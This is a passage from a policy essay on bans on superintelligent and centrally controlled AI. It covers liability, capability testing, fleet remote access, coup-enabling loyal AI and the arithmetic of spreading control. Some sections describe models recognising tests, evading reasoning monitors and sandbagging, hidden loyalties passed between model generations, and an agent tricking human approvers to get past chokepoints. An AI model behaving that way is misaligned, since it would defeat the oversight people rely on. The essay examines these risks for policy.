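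Smith would also let the government halt or delay the release of a frontier model that it considered too dangerous. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, compares this with a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards for each new level of ability. These limits would change over time, whereas Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. Giella adds that OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic about giving the government power to block models.

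### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre would ban outright only what regulators can define precisely and check, which is why he wants limits on computation. For anything less clear-cut, he would start with liability, the rules on who pays for harm. In *Keep the Future Human* he argues that a law should not depend on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth and ability, has arrived, because people will never all agree on the answer. He looks instead at how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is, and he considers the combination of all three the most dangerous.

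Developers of systems that are high in all three would face strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness and already applies to people who handle explosives or keep wild animals. The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full damages from any company that created, provided or hosted the system, and the companies would have to divide the damages between them. End users would not be strictly liable. In some cases executives could face criminal charges, and a judge could order a company to stop work that endangered the public.

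A developer could escape strict liability by proving that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre calls this a safe harbour. Anyone harmed by a system that qualifies would usually have to show that somebody was at fault.

A self-driving car is autonomous, since nobody approves each turn, and it may drive better than most people. But it can't write a contract or break into a computer, so it is narrow, and its maker can claim the safe harbour. If it hits a cyclist, the existing rules for cars apply, and Aguirre's scheme adds nothing to them.

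An expert system might answer questions about medicine, law and engineering better than human specialists do. If it responds only when asked and can't send messages, run programs or spend money, it is general and highly capable but passive, so it also qualifies. If a doctor follows its advice and gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient has to find someone who was careless, possibly the doctor. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose work Pinsent Masons summarises, examined how professionals could be liable for AI harms if they failed to use reasonable skill and care.

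Finally, suppose a company connects the same model to email, a bank account and a computer, and tells it to find more customers. The model breaks into a competitor's database and copies the customer list. This agent has all three properties, so the competitor need only prove that the agent caused the loss. The developer and the company hosting the model would be liable even if neither had expected a break-in.

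The expert system and the agent contain the same model, so a customer could turn the expert system into an agent with a short program that carries out each recommendation and feeds back the result. It is unclear whether the developer should then lose its safe harbour. Aguirre says regulators should assume that users will strip any removable safeguard from a widely available model. By that reasoning, a developer could hardly call a model passive if anyone can download it and connect it to other software. A company that kept the model on its own servers would have a better case if it looked for and blocked such programs.

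Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose an agent earned its developer $2 billion a year but had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $5 billion a year, so society would be better off without the agent. But a developer worth $200 billion could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be only $200 million a year, and it would still profit by going ahead. Criminal charges against executives would help, because executives could go to prison even if the company went bankrupt. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks. He wants it mainly because legislators could introduce it quickly while they prepare a licensing system with stricter requirements for more capable models.

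### What a test can show

A rule that limits what AI tools can do depends on how well their abilities can be measured. A test records what a model did with particular instructions and tools, which is the least it can do. The model might do much better with clearer instructions, more time or more attempts.

Suppose a regulator asks a model 100 times to plan a cyberattack on a water company, and every plan fails. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would still pass this test about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A criminal who made 1,000 attempts with the same model would almost certainly get at least one working plan. Passing the test may therefore mean little if attackers can make many more attempts than the testers did. These figures assume that the attempts are independent.

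Testers can also miss a dangerous capability because they didn't think of the task that would reveal it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, want developers to look for dangerous capabilities before release, but they don't expect these assessments to be comprehensive, because people find uses that nobody foresaw. They conclude that society has to keep monitoring models after release.

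People can also add abilities to a finished model by training it further on specialist material, connecting it to search engines and laboratory software, or having many copies divide up a task. Removing safeguards can take even less effort. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

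Sanders and Casar try to anticipate this by including systems that someone could easily modify. But a modification that takes a team of researchers six months may take a student one evening after the team publishes its method. A model could therefore be legal at release and illegal a year later, even though its developer had changed nothing.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. They do not prove that the model hid any abilities. But under a capability cap, a model that wanted to be released would have a reason to score badly, and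 a regulator could not assume that a low score reflected the model's real abilities.

Tests are better at proving that a model exceeds a cap than at proving that it doesn't. A model that breaks into a well-protected computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may be incapable, badly instructed or hiding its ability. It therefore matters who bears the burden of proof. If regulators had to prove that a model was over the cap, they would miss some dangerous models, while developers who had to prove that their models were under it could rarely do so with test results alone.

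Rules about design could avoid some of this uncertainty. In "Engineering the future", part of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The most reliable reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to help them prove more. But a proof covers only what its author stated precisely, and "the program stops when someone presses this button" is much easier to state mathematically than "the program never manipulates anyone".

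### Whether a tool stays a tool

Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be an entity in its own right, not a tool. Many people hope that developers can avoid this by building only tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for this approach in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI.

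Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The program plans routes far better than a person can. It scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user may take that route, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought a far more powerful AI could work the same way as Google Maps, by calculating the best action for achieving some aim and explaining the result to a person. He argued that such a system would have no reason to trick its user, because it would not be trying to bring anything about.

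The writer Gwern Branwen answered this line of thought in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that people will prefer agents because agents get more done. He also argued that an agent can become better even at answering questions because, unlike a tool, it doesn't have to wait for a person to choose which data to study, which experiments to run and when to use other software.

Commercial pressure to drop human checks could be strong. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, the AI needs 10 seconds for each, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. With checking, the job takes a little over seven hours. Without it, the AI finishes in 33 minutes, about 13 times as fast. If a better model needs only one second per step, the unchecked job takes just over three minutes and is 121 times as fast as the checked one. The faster the AI gets, the larger the factor by which checking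 slows the job. An employee who has to approve 200 steps may also stop reading them, in which case the AI is acting as an agent even though the company officially uses it as a tool.

Events since then have largely supported Branwen's prediction about markets. In 2025 Aguirre could still write that people were centrally involved in what most AI systems were doing. By the end of 2026, the leading companies were selling agents that worked through long software projects, and the July incident at OpenAI involved more than a thousand agents at once. Karnofsky was right that very capable tools were possible, because people used chatbots for years mainly to get answers. But developers soon connected the same models to browsers and computers.

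No law stopped companies from building agents, so this history doesn't show that a legal limit would fail. If a legislature capped autonomy for everyone, a company would no longer lose customers to a rival with a faster agent. Branwen's point about learning is harder to answer. If agents also give better answers, then a country that allows only tools will have less capable AI even for research and advice, and the temptation to break the rule will grow as agents improve. Aguirre suggests combining several limited components, including ordinary software, into a system whose work people can follow at each stage. That could recover some of the lost ability, although the checks would take time.

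### Preventing misuse without losing legitimate use

Any limit on an AI tool's abilities also affects people who would have used those abilities well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, so the tradeoff does not cover accidents or systems that act against their users' wishes.

Suppose a chemistry model receives a million requests, of which 100 come from people trying to make poisons. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 2% of the others would stop 90 dangerous requests, but it would also turn away about 20,000 from students, doctors and chemists. That is probably justified if one success could kill thousands of people, but it would not be if the filter were meant to stop rude jokes. Early filters could be very crude. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, for example, refused to draw Joe Biden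 announcing his campaign in a funny hat, according to Anderljung and Hazell.

They argue that limits on capabilities make sense when the possible harm is great, other measures are not enough, and the dangerous ability can be restricted without losing much else. Sometimes governments can act at a later point instead. A design for a poison is harmless until someone makes the poison, so governments can restrict the ingredients, as they already do for chemical weapons. Governments can also restrict who uses a model. Microsoft's proposal includes a version of this, which would require cloud companies to know which customers are using AI models.

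By these conditions, a narrow limit on a model that designs poisons is fairly easy to defend, since few people need one and a laboratory could apply for access. It would be much harder to stop AI from writing fraudulent emails, because a model that can write a convincing email for a bank can also write one for someone impersonating the bank. Microsoft's proposed limit on breaking encryption falls somewhere in between. The potential harm is enormous, but security researchers have to attack encryption to find and repair its weaknesses. A ban would need to exempt them, or they would have to guess what a criminal's AI could do.

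The ban on matching human performance is the least targeted of the proposals, because it would remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones. Aguirre, who also wants to stop short of AGI, thinks people would lose surprisingly little. Narrow systems already outperform people at many scientific tasks, and he would give biologists and doctors better tools instead of replacing them. He concedes that slower progress on cures for diseases would be a real loss, but argues that humanity can wait until someone knows how to build more powerful systems safely, and that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits. People who are seriously ill now are much less likely to benefit, and some would die during the wait. How much their deaths should count against the ban depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, which supporters and opponents of these bills disagree about more than anything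 in the drafting.

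## Which forms of central control a ban could cover

To ban embedded centralised control, legislators would first have to decide which kinds to include. Control can become centralised in at least four ways, which differ in who ends up holding it.

| Form | Who holds the control | What a rule would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| AI in command of a critical system | The AI system | Letting AI take the gravest decisions, or run the system when nobody can stop it |
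| Remote channel into a fleet | The manufacturer or operator, or anyone who breaks into its servers | Keeping a channel through which one party can direct or disable many machines |
| AI loyal to one person or group | That person or group | Building AI that puts their orders above the law, openly or in secret |
| One model in use everywhere | Nobody by design, but possibly its developer or anyone who finds a flaw in it | Depending on a single supplier for critical work |

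Lawmakers have so far concentrated on AI in command of weapons and on foreign companies' remote access to machines.

### An AI system in command of a critical system

Governments agree most readily about nuclear weapons. In Peru in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a briefing, also published by the White House, that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement includes no penalties or inspections.

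American law contains a similar principle. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces a passage from the annual defence act under the title *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The passage makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". It is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for officials who ignore it.

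In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version, but only the committee had approved the Senate's.

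The Senate draft would still let AI influence the decision. It doesn't include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. AI could also help to detect an attack. If a warning system reports 200 incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond, the president still makes the decision, but with little information beyond the system's report. A rule could require a second warning from equipment that uses different software, but it would be much harder to write a rule that prevents a frightened president from believing the first warning.

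A ban on machine command would also leave a single human in charge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the US president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and military leaders must then transmit and carry out the order. The order passes through officers who could refuse it, although the law requires them to obey, so this is not quite embedded centralised control. If the armed forces replaced those officers with software that accepted any valid presidential code, the president would have a built-in channel to the weapons. The policy on positive human actions therefore protects the officers' role in carrying out the order as well as the president's role in giving it.

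For civilian systems, the closest law is the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answers too much), ignore or reverse their output, and stop them safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for most types of high-risk system, including those in critical infrastructure, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for the rest.

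The EU AI Act covers power grids only in part. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page says that AI counts as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in running electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic or digital infrastructure. One example is a system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's guide to the Commission's draft guidelines, calls this category narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once. A program that chooses which power stations to run to keep costs down may therefore not count as high-risk, even though a bad decision could black out a region.

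The Act places the stop button with the organisation that uses the system, so the duty doesn't create one switch for the whole continent. But it generally sets no minimum number of people who must agree before an AI system, such as one that helps to run a grid, does something serious. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

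Nobody could approve every action of such a system. When lightning strikes a power line, equipment has to disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. A workable rule would let machines handle such emergencies, limit how much of the grid any one AI system could direct, and ensure that people could take over. If an AI system has run forty power stations for ten years, the staff who shut it off may no longer remember how to run them by hand. American senators have raised a similar concern about soldiers. Liang reports that the committee's draft would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the retention of essential military skills.

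### One operator's channel into a fleet

In 2025 the transport company Ruter, which says it runs half of Norway's public transport (Fortune, 2025), tested whether someone could access its electric buses remotely. It took a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from VDL to an isolated site in the mountains. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus.

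Yutong disputes Ruter's account. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. The accounts differ partly because Ruter describes what the connection makes possible, while Yutong describes how it uses the connection. A ban should cover what the connection makes possible, because a new owner, a government order or a hacker could quickly change how it is used. Inspectors can also test what it makes possible by isolating a bus, as Ruter did, and checking which parts respond to outside signals.

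Lithuania has gone furthest in turning this concern into law. In November 2024 its parliament voted to stop companies from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar farms, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts (kW). According to ESMC, a trade body for European solar manufacturers, these companies may not have access that lets them change an installation's power output or switch it on or off. The rule has applied to new installations since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026. Grid operators may not connect an installation that breaks the rule, and since June 2026 they have been able to disconnect those already connected, according to *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026).

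The law does not ban the equipment itself. The broadcaster LRT (2024) reported that more than 1,000 Lithuanian solar and wind farms exceed the threshold, and that their owners may keep Chinese machinery if they add safeguards. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* says the law covers remote access for updates, maintenance and configuration only where no third party is involved. A Chinese manufacturer can therefore still supply an update if someone else handles the access.

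The Lithuanian law has two weaknesses as a model for a general ban. It restricts companies by country of origin, so a single Lithuanian firm could legally take over the remote controls of all 1,000 farms. Its size threshold also applies to each installation separately. A manufacturer with remote access to 20,000 rooftop systems of 10 kW each would control 200 MW, as much as 2,000 installations at the threshold, but the law would not apply to any of the rooftop systems. A ban on centralised control would have to count together all the systems that one party can access.

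The US Commerce Department took a similar approach to cars in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, its connected-vehicle rule bars the sale of new passenger cars whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The rule still allows American carmakers to keep remote access to every car they sell.

Laws about manufacturers also don't cover channels that owners leave open by accident. *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks* (Casey, October 2026) describes a Dutch study of commercial solar systems that anyone could reach over the internet. An attacker who can take over thousands of these systems has central control, even though nobody built it for them.

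The hardest fleets to write rules for are those whose operators have a good reason to control them remotely. A company that runs 5,000 driverless taxis has to be able to call them back before a hurricane, so a strict ban would make the service impossible. A milder ban might let the company stop its taxis but not steer them, or require it to divide them among several control centres with separate keys. Even the power to stop them could be dangerous, because 5,000 taxis halting at once can block ambulances.

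### Robots with general abilities

The damage someone can do through a remote channel depends on what the machines it controls can do. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control. In their most detailed scenario, hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping.

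Vermeer and colleagues advise manufacturers to prefer specialised robots and to include only the features that a task needs. For example, a hospital could carry clean sheets between floors with a robotic cart, or with a humanoid robot that can also open doors and pick things up. Someone who hijacked the cart could block a corridor or run into people, while someone who hijacked the humanoid could also take drugs from a cupboard or disconnect a patient's equipment. Even with no protection against hacking, the cart can do less damage because it can't handle objects.

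The RAND researchers worry more about some combinations of abilities than about any single one. In their view, the worst cases involve robots that move easily, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run an AGI model. They suggest banning such robots in some sensitive places or regulating them carefully. In all civilian settings, they would prohibit weaponised robots that have general abilities and AGI. They also consider a rule that would keep AGI out of all robot controllers, with narrow AI handling navigation and the task at hand.

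A limit on a robot's computing power can conflict with a ban on central control. If people still want the robot to do work too complicated for its own computer, the obvious solution is to connect it to a large model in a data centre, which would then direct every robot of the same make. Vermeer and colleagues would restrict this by forbidding robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, so most robots would have to stay fairly simple.

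Several of their other suggestions would also create remote channels. They would require mobile robots to have receivers that let authorised people steer them away from danger or shut them down safely. Whoever could send that signal to every robot in the country would have embedded centralised control. Their proposal for "keep-away" transmitters is easier to reconcile with a ban. A refinery could broadcast a signal that makes nearby drones turn back. If the transmitter had a range of one kilometre, a thief who stole it could affect only the drones within that distance.

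The researchers admit that almost every comprehensive restriction has an economic cost, because the features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They expect inspectors to struggle with the number of robots, and some companies to design products that comply with the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose. Present law gives them little to build on. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) review policy in the US, EU and UK and conclude that the rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't cover the full range of risks.

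### AI that serves one person or group

A country could have no foreign channels into its machines and still build a robot army that obeys one general. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three developments that would make a coup easier. AI systems could be openly loyal to an institution's leader, they could be secretly loyal to someone else, or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

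Open loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the authors' examples, a military hurriedly buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. A ban could require the law to come first, and the authors recommend training AI systems to obey it. But a president might send robots to surround parliament "for its protection", and a court might declare the order illegal while the president's lawyers defend it. The robots would then need some way to decide whose reading of the law to follow. The authors accept that nobody has worked out how AI should behave in such a crisis.

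They therefore also want to limit how many weapons any one person can command. One way is to keep the ordinary chain of command, with junior officers each in charge of a small group of machines, so that a general can command a large force only through them. Another is to let large groups of machines act together but require several senior officials to approve their orders, and possibly give a court a veto. The limit would have to be well below half the army, because a few battalions have historically been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

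The Senate's draft is the closest thing to a law on this. As Liang describes it, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that commanders hold ultimate responsibility for the use of force. It doesn't address how many weapons one person commands, so one commander with 10,000 obedient drones could comply with it.

Secret loyalty would be harder to regulate because inspectors would first have to find it. Researchers at Forethought worry most about the head of a leading AI company, who could order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on to the next until a version ended up in military equipment. By the time the army tested the equipment, the loyalty might be several generations old and very hard for tests to detect. The researchers recommend that independent auditors examine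 the training data and code as well as the finished model, and that different teams control different stages of development. A company could record a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training. Any later change to the model would change the fingerprint, which would reveal tampering but not a loyalty that was already there when training finished.

Milder hidden loyalties are probably common in commerce. A shopping assistant might favour its developer's products without telling the customer, and a law against every AI system with undisclosed interests would treat that as an attempt to seize power. Legislators could leave such cases to consumer law and apply the ban to AI in the armed forces, government, critical infrastructure and AI development.

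A ban on built-in channels would largely not cover sole access to powerful AI. An official with the only copy of a superb hacking system can use it to break into other people's fleets without owning one. Forethought proposes sharing such abilities more widely, by giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems and by making strategic advice widely available. A ban would still help indirectly, because a hacker would have fewer channels to seize.

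The authors also hope that contracts will restrain governments, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. Events in 2026 make this seem less likely. In January the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove its contract's safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

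The report suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. The ban would need an exception for this switch. It could end a coup by machines, but a plotter who held it could switch off every unit that might defend the government and leave his own running. Using the switch would have to be subject to the same limits as any other order.

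### One supplier's model in use everywhere

Control can also become centralised without a built-in channel for commands. If every hospital in a country downloaded the same open-weight model to set drug doses and ran it on its own computers, the developer couldn't send the hospitals commands, and any hospital could switch off its copy without asking anyone. A ban on built-in channels would not apply. But if the model misread one unusual combination of test results, every hospital would make the same mistake with the same kind of patient.

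An attacker could exploit this sameness. Perlo and colleagues note that someone might arrange a scene or write text that a robot's model interprets as a dangerous instruction. An image that fools one robot would probably fool others running the same model, so the attacker could put it on posters in a hundred cities. The robots it fooled would all act on the same instruction, even if no network connected them.

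A model can spread through an institution simply because it is good. In a scenario from Forethought's report, an army has several AI advisers to choose from, but most officers use the same one because it is better than the others. Plotters break into that adviser and have it tell everyone at once that their coup has already succeeded and that most of the military supports it.

Buying from several suppliers would limit how much a single flaw can affect. Suppose each supplier's model has a 1% chance of a disastrous fault in a given year. If one supplier serves all the hospitals, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. With four suppliers of equal size and independent faults, the chance of at least one disaster rises to almost 4%, but each affects only a quarter of the hospitals. All four would fail in the same year only about once in 100 million years. The average number of hospitals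 that fail each year stays the same. The country would have local emergencies more often but almost never a national one, and during a local emergency the other hospitals could take patients.

Those odds depend on the faults being independent. If four suppliers all adapt the same underlying model, their products may share its weaknesses, and so may models trained on its answers. For the same reason, Forethought wants the military to buy weapons from several manufacturers, and those manufacturers to use AI from different projects. Otherwise, a single compromised AI system could corrupt every design. A purchasing rule would therefore have to cover where a model came from as well as who sold it.

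Competition law is the nearest existing tool, but in the US and the EU a company may lawfully dominate a market by having the best product. Governments have more freedom to require diversity in what they buy for themselves, though some departments would then have to use the second-best or third-best model, and officials would have to set a maximum share for each model. Forethought expects the pressure towards a single supplier to grow, because a leading model is very expensive to develop, but serving one more customer costs very little.

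### The software-update problem

Nearly every device that runs software needs software fixes after it is sold. If someone discovers that a stranger can take control of a delivery robot, the manufacturer writes a fix and sends it to every robot. Each robot typically checks the update for a digital signature, a code that only someone with the manufacturer's secret key can produce, and installs the update if the signature is valid. A manufacturer that wanted to hijack the robots, or a thief who had stolen the key, would send instructions by the same route, signed with the same key, and the robots could not distinguish them from a real fix.

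If a ban blocked all software updates from the manufacturer, every known flaw would remain unfixed. Exempting security updates would leave the manufacturer in control of the whole fleet, because it could call almost any software change a security update. Legislators would have to allow updates but restrict how anyone may use the update system.

Vermeer and colleagues would let robots receive updates only by wire, while stationary at an authorised charging station. This would prevent strangers from reprogramming robots by radio and faulty updates from interrupting robots at work. But if the manufacturer were hostile or someone had stolen its key, the robots would still receive a hostile update the next time they charged.

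Ruter is adding a delay to incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus. It found this was possible because the bus had only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world. Lithuania's law has a similar effect when owners bring in a third party to handle updates. Both arrangements prevent the manufacturer from changing the machines alone, which is probably as close as a ban can come to removing central control while still allowing repairs. A law could require a second signature from an independent inspector and require robots to reject any update without it. But the inspector would need to understand the code, because a hostile instruction can stay inactive for months among thousands of harmless lines. An inspector who approved updates for every manufacturer would also be another central target, although a thief would still need the manufacturer's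 key.

Inspecting an update also takes time, and attackers may already be using the flaw it fixes. If they are hijacking 500 robots a day from a fleet of 200,000, a two-day inspection would allow them to take 1,000 robots, or 0.5% of the fleet. Counting only the robots lost, the delay is worthwhile if more than one update in 200 is hostile, and the true share is surely far lower. But 200,000 robots under one command could attack a whole country at once, which almost everyone would consider more than 200 times as bad as losing 1,000. The worse such an attack would be, the longer the delay that can be justified in law. An exception for urgent repairs would save some of those 1,000 robots, but a thief with the manufacturer's key could mark a hostile update as urgent.

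## Whether spreading control out lowers the risk

A ban on embedded centralised control would divide command of AI tools and machines among many parties. Whether that makes a disaster less likely depends on how many of those parties have to fail before it happens, and whether they tend to fail together.

Suppose one company controls a country's entire fleet of delivery robots, and each year there is a 1% chance that a hacker takes control of the robots. If ten companies each control a tenth of the fleet and independently face the same 1% risk, the chance that all ten lose control in the same year is 0.01^10, which is practically zero. But the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10).

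Now suppose all ten companies use the same component, and each year there is also a 0.1% chance that a flaw in it lets a hacker take over every fleet at once. The chance of total failure is then 0.1%, nearly all of it from the flaw. That is about a tenth of the risk with one company, but splitting the fleet among a hundred companies would not reduce it any further. Even two companies would bring it down to 0.11%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same reasoning for AI models:

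chance that all fail = π + (1 − π) × α^m.

Here π is the chance of a shared failure, α is each party's own chance of failing, and m is the number of parties. As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but π stays the same.

Many disasters would not require all ten fleets. The table shows how often enough companies would fail to cause one.

| Companies whose failure causes the disaster | Separate failures only | With the shared flaw |
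|---|---|---|
| All ten | Practically never | 0.1% |
| Any three | 0.011% | 0.11% |
| Any two | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| Any one | 9.6% | 9.7% |

A single company controlling the whole fleet would fail in 1% of years, or 1.1% with the flaw. Dividing the fleet among companies therefore helps if a disaster requires robots from at least two of them, but makes a disaster almost ten times as likely if one company's robots are enough.

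These figures assume that a small company protects its robots as well as a large one does. If each of the ten had a 3% chance of failing in a given year, two or more would fail in about 3.5% of years, which is worse than leaving everything with the one large company. A law that divides control would also need to set security standards for the smaller controllers.

### Luuk's model of intelligence and control

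Control can also be spread out by making an agent get approval from other parties before it acts, as the chokepoints Luuk proposes would do. His formula separates intelligence, knowledge and control. He calls one system more intelligent than another if it more often proposes ideas that turn out to be right when tested, given the same information and the same amount of computing. Knowledge is whatever the system can look up with the permissions it starts with. If the system breaks into a database to learn more, Luuk counts that as a gain in control.

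Luuk uses Archimedes to show why the difference matters. Archimedes was probably as clever as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked mathematics and measurements that people needed another two thousand years to produce. Luuk argues that a superintelligent system would also have to wait for experiments. Conversely, rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state, because they controlled its police, budget and army.

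Luuk also derives a limit on how much faster a more intelligent agent can make discoveries. Intelligence is again the chance of picking the best available idea instead of a random one, and a random idea is productive with probability r. Compared with an agent of lower intelligence L, an agent of intelligence H has an advantage in speed of

advantage = (H + (1 − H) × r) ÷ (L + (1 − L) × r).

When H = 0.9 and L = 0.1, the more intelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast if half of the ideas are productive, because guessing works well for both agents. If 1% are productive, it is 8.3 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed H ÷ L, which is 9 here, however hard the problem is.

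The simulation contains 100 real hypotheses and, in the harder scenarios, 900 dead ends. Each real hypothesis works like a switch that raises or lowers an overall score, and its effect depends on how several other switches are set. The agent keeps a change if the score rises. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In the scenarios with chokepoints, Luuk chose ten hypotheses that unlocked many others and made their tests take 20 times as long in the digital scenarios and 5 times as long in the physical ones. He ran six scenarios 100 times each at five levels of intelligence, and measured how long agents took to make all the progress they could.

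| Scenario | Ordinary agent (0.1) | Superintelligent agent (0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital setting, chokepoints made the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long. It had done the quick tests first and put off the slow ones, so it ended up with little to do except wait for approvals. Luuk concludes that chokepoints hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately.

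That is true of the ratio, but the absolute times are less reassuring. Chokepoints added 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the ordinary agent's. Even with chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finished in 51.5 units, well before an ordinary agent with no chokepoints. People defending against such an agent would gain time but still be slower.

### Whether the chokepoints would hold

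These results all assume that an agent has to wait at every chokepoint. Suppose it could instead spend one unit of time trying to trick the official in charge, with a 10% chance of success per attempt. It would get through after ten units on average, half the 20-unit digital delay. If two officials had to approve and the agent had to fool both at once, its chance would fall to 1% per attempt. It would then need 100 units on average, so waiting would be quicker.

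The second official helps this much only if the two make independent mistakes. If both ask the same AI adviser whether a request is safe, an agent that fools the adviser fools both officials, and the figure is back to ten units. For this reason, Luuk recommends separating duties and checking identities independently, but his simulation doesn't test either measure. It also includes only one agent at a time, with no rivals.

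Another strong assumption is that each test takes a fixed amount of time. Luuk concedes that an agent might invent a better instrument and then run all its later experiments much faster. The model also leaves out discoveries that an agent could make by reasoning alone.

Luuk's most important caveat concerns purely digital settings, where an experiment can run at computer speed. An agent looking for a weakness in a bank's software might try thousands of attacks in the time a chemist needs to prepare one sample. If it finds a way around the approvals, it can transfer money or reconfigure a cloud service before anyone responds. Luuk accepts that limits on control can't stop it in that case, so he wants critical digital systems to include physical steps, such as a key that someone has to turn. He expects commercial pressure against the delays these steps would cause.

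### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The arithmetic and the chokepoints both depend on independence, which researchers have begun to measure for AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies and used different designs. If that continues, buying from several suppliers will provide less protection as their products improve.

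For a panel of models, the average correlation between their errors (φ) gives an estimate of how many independent votes the panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

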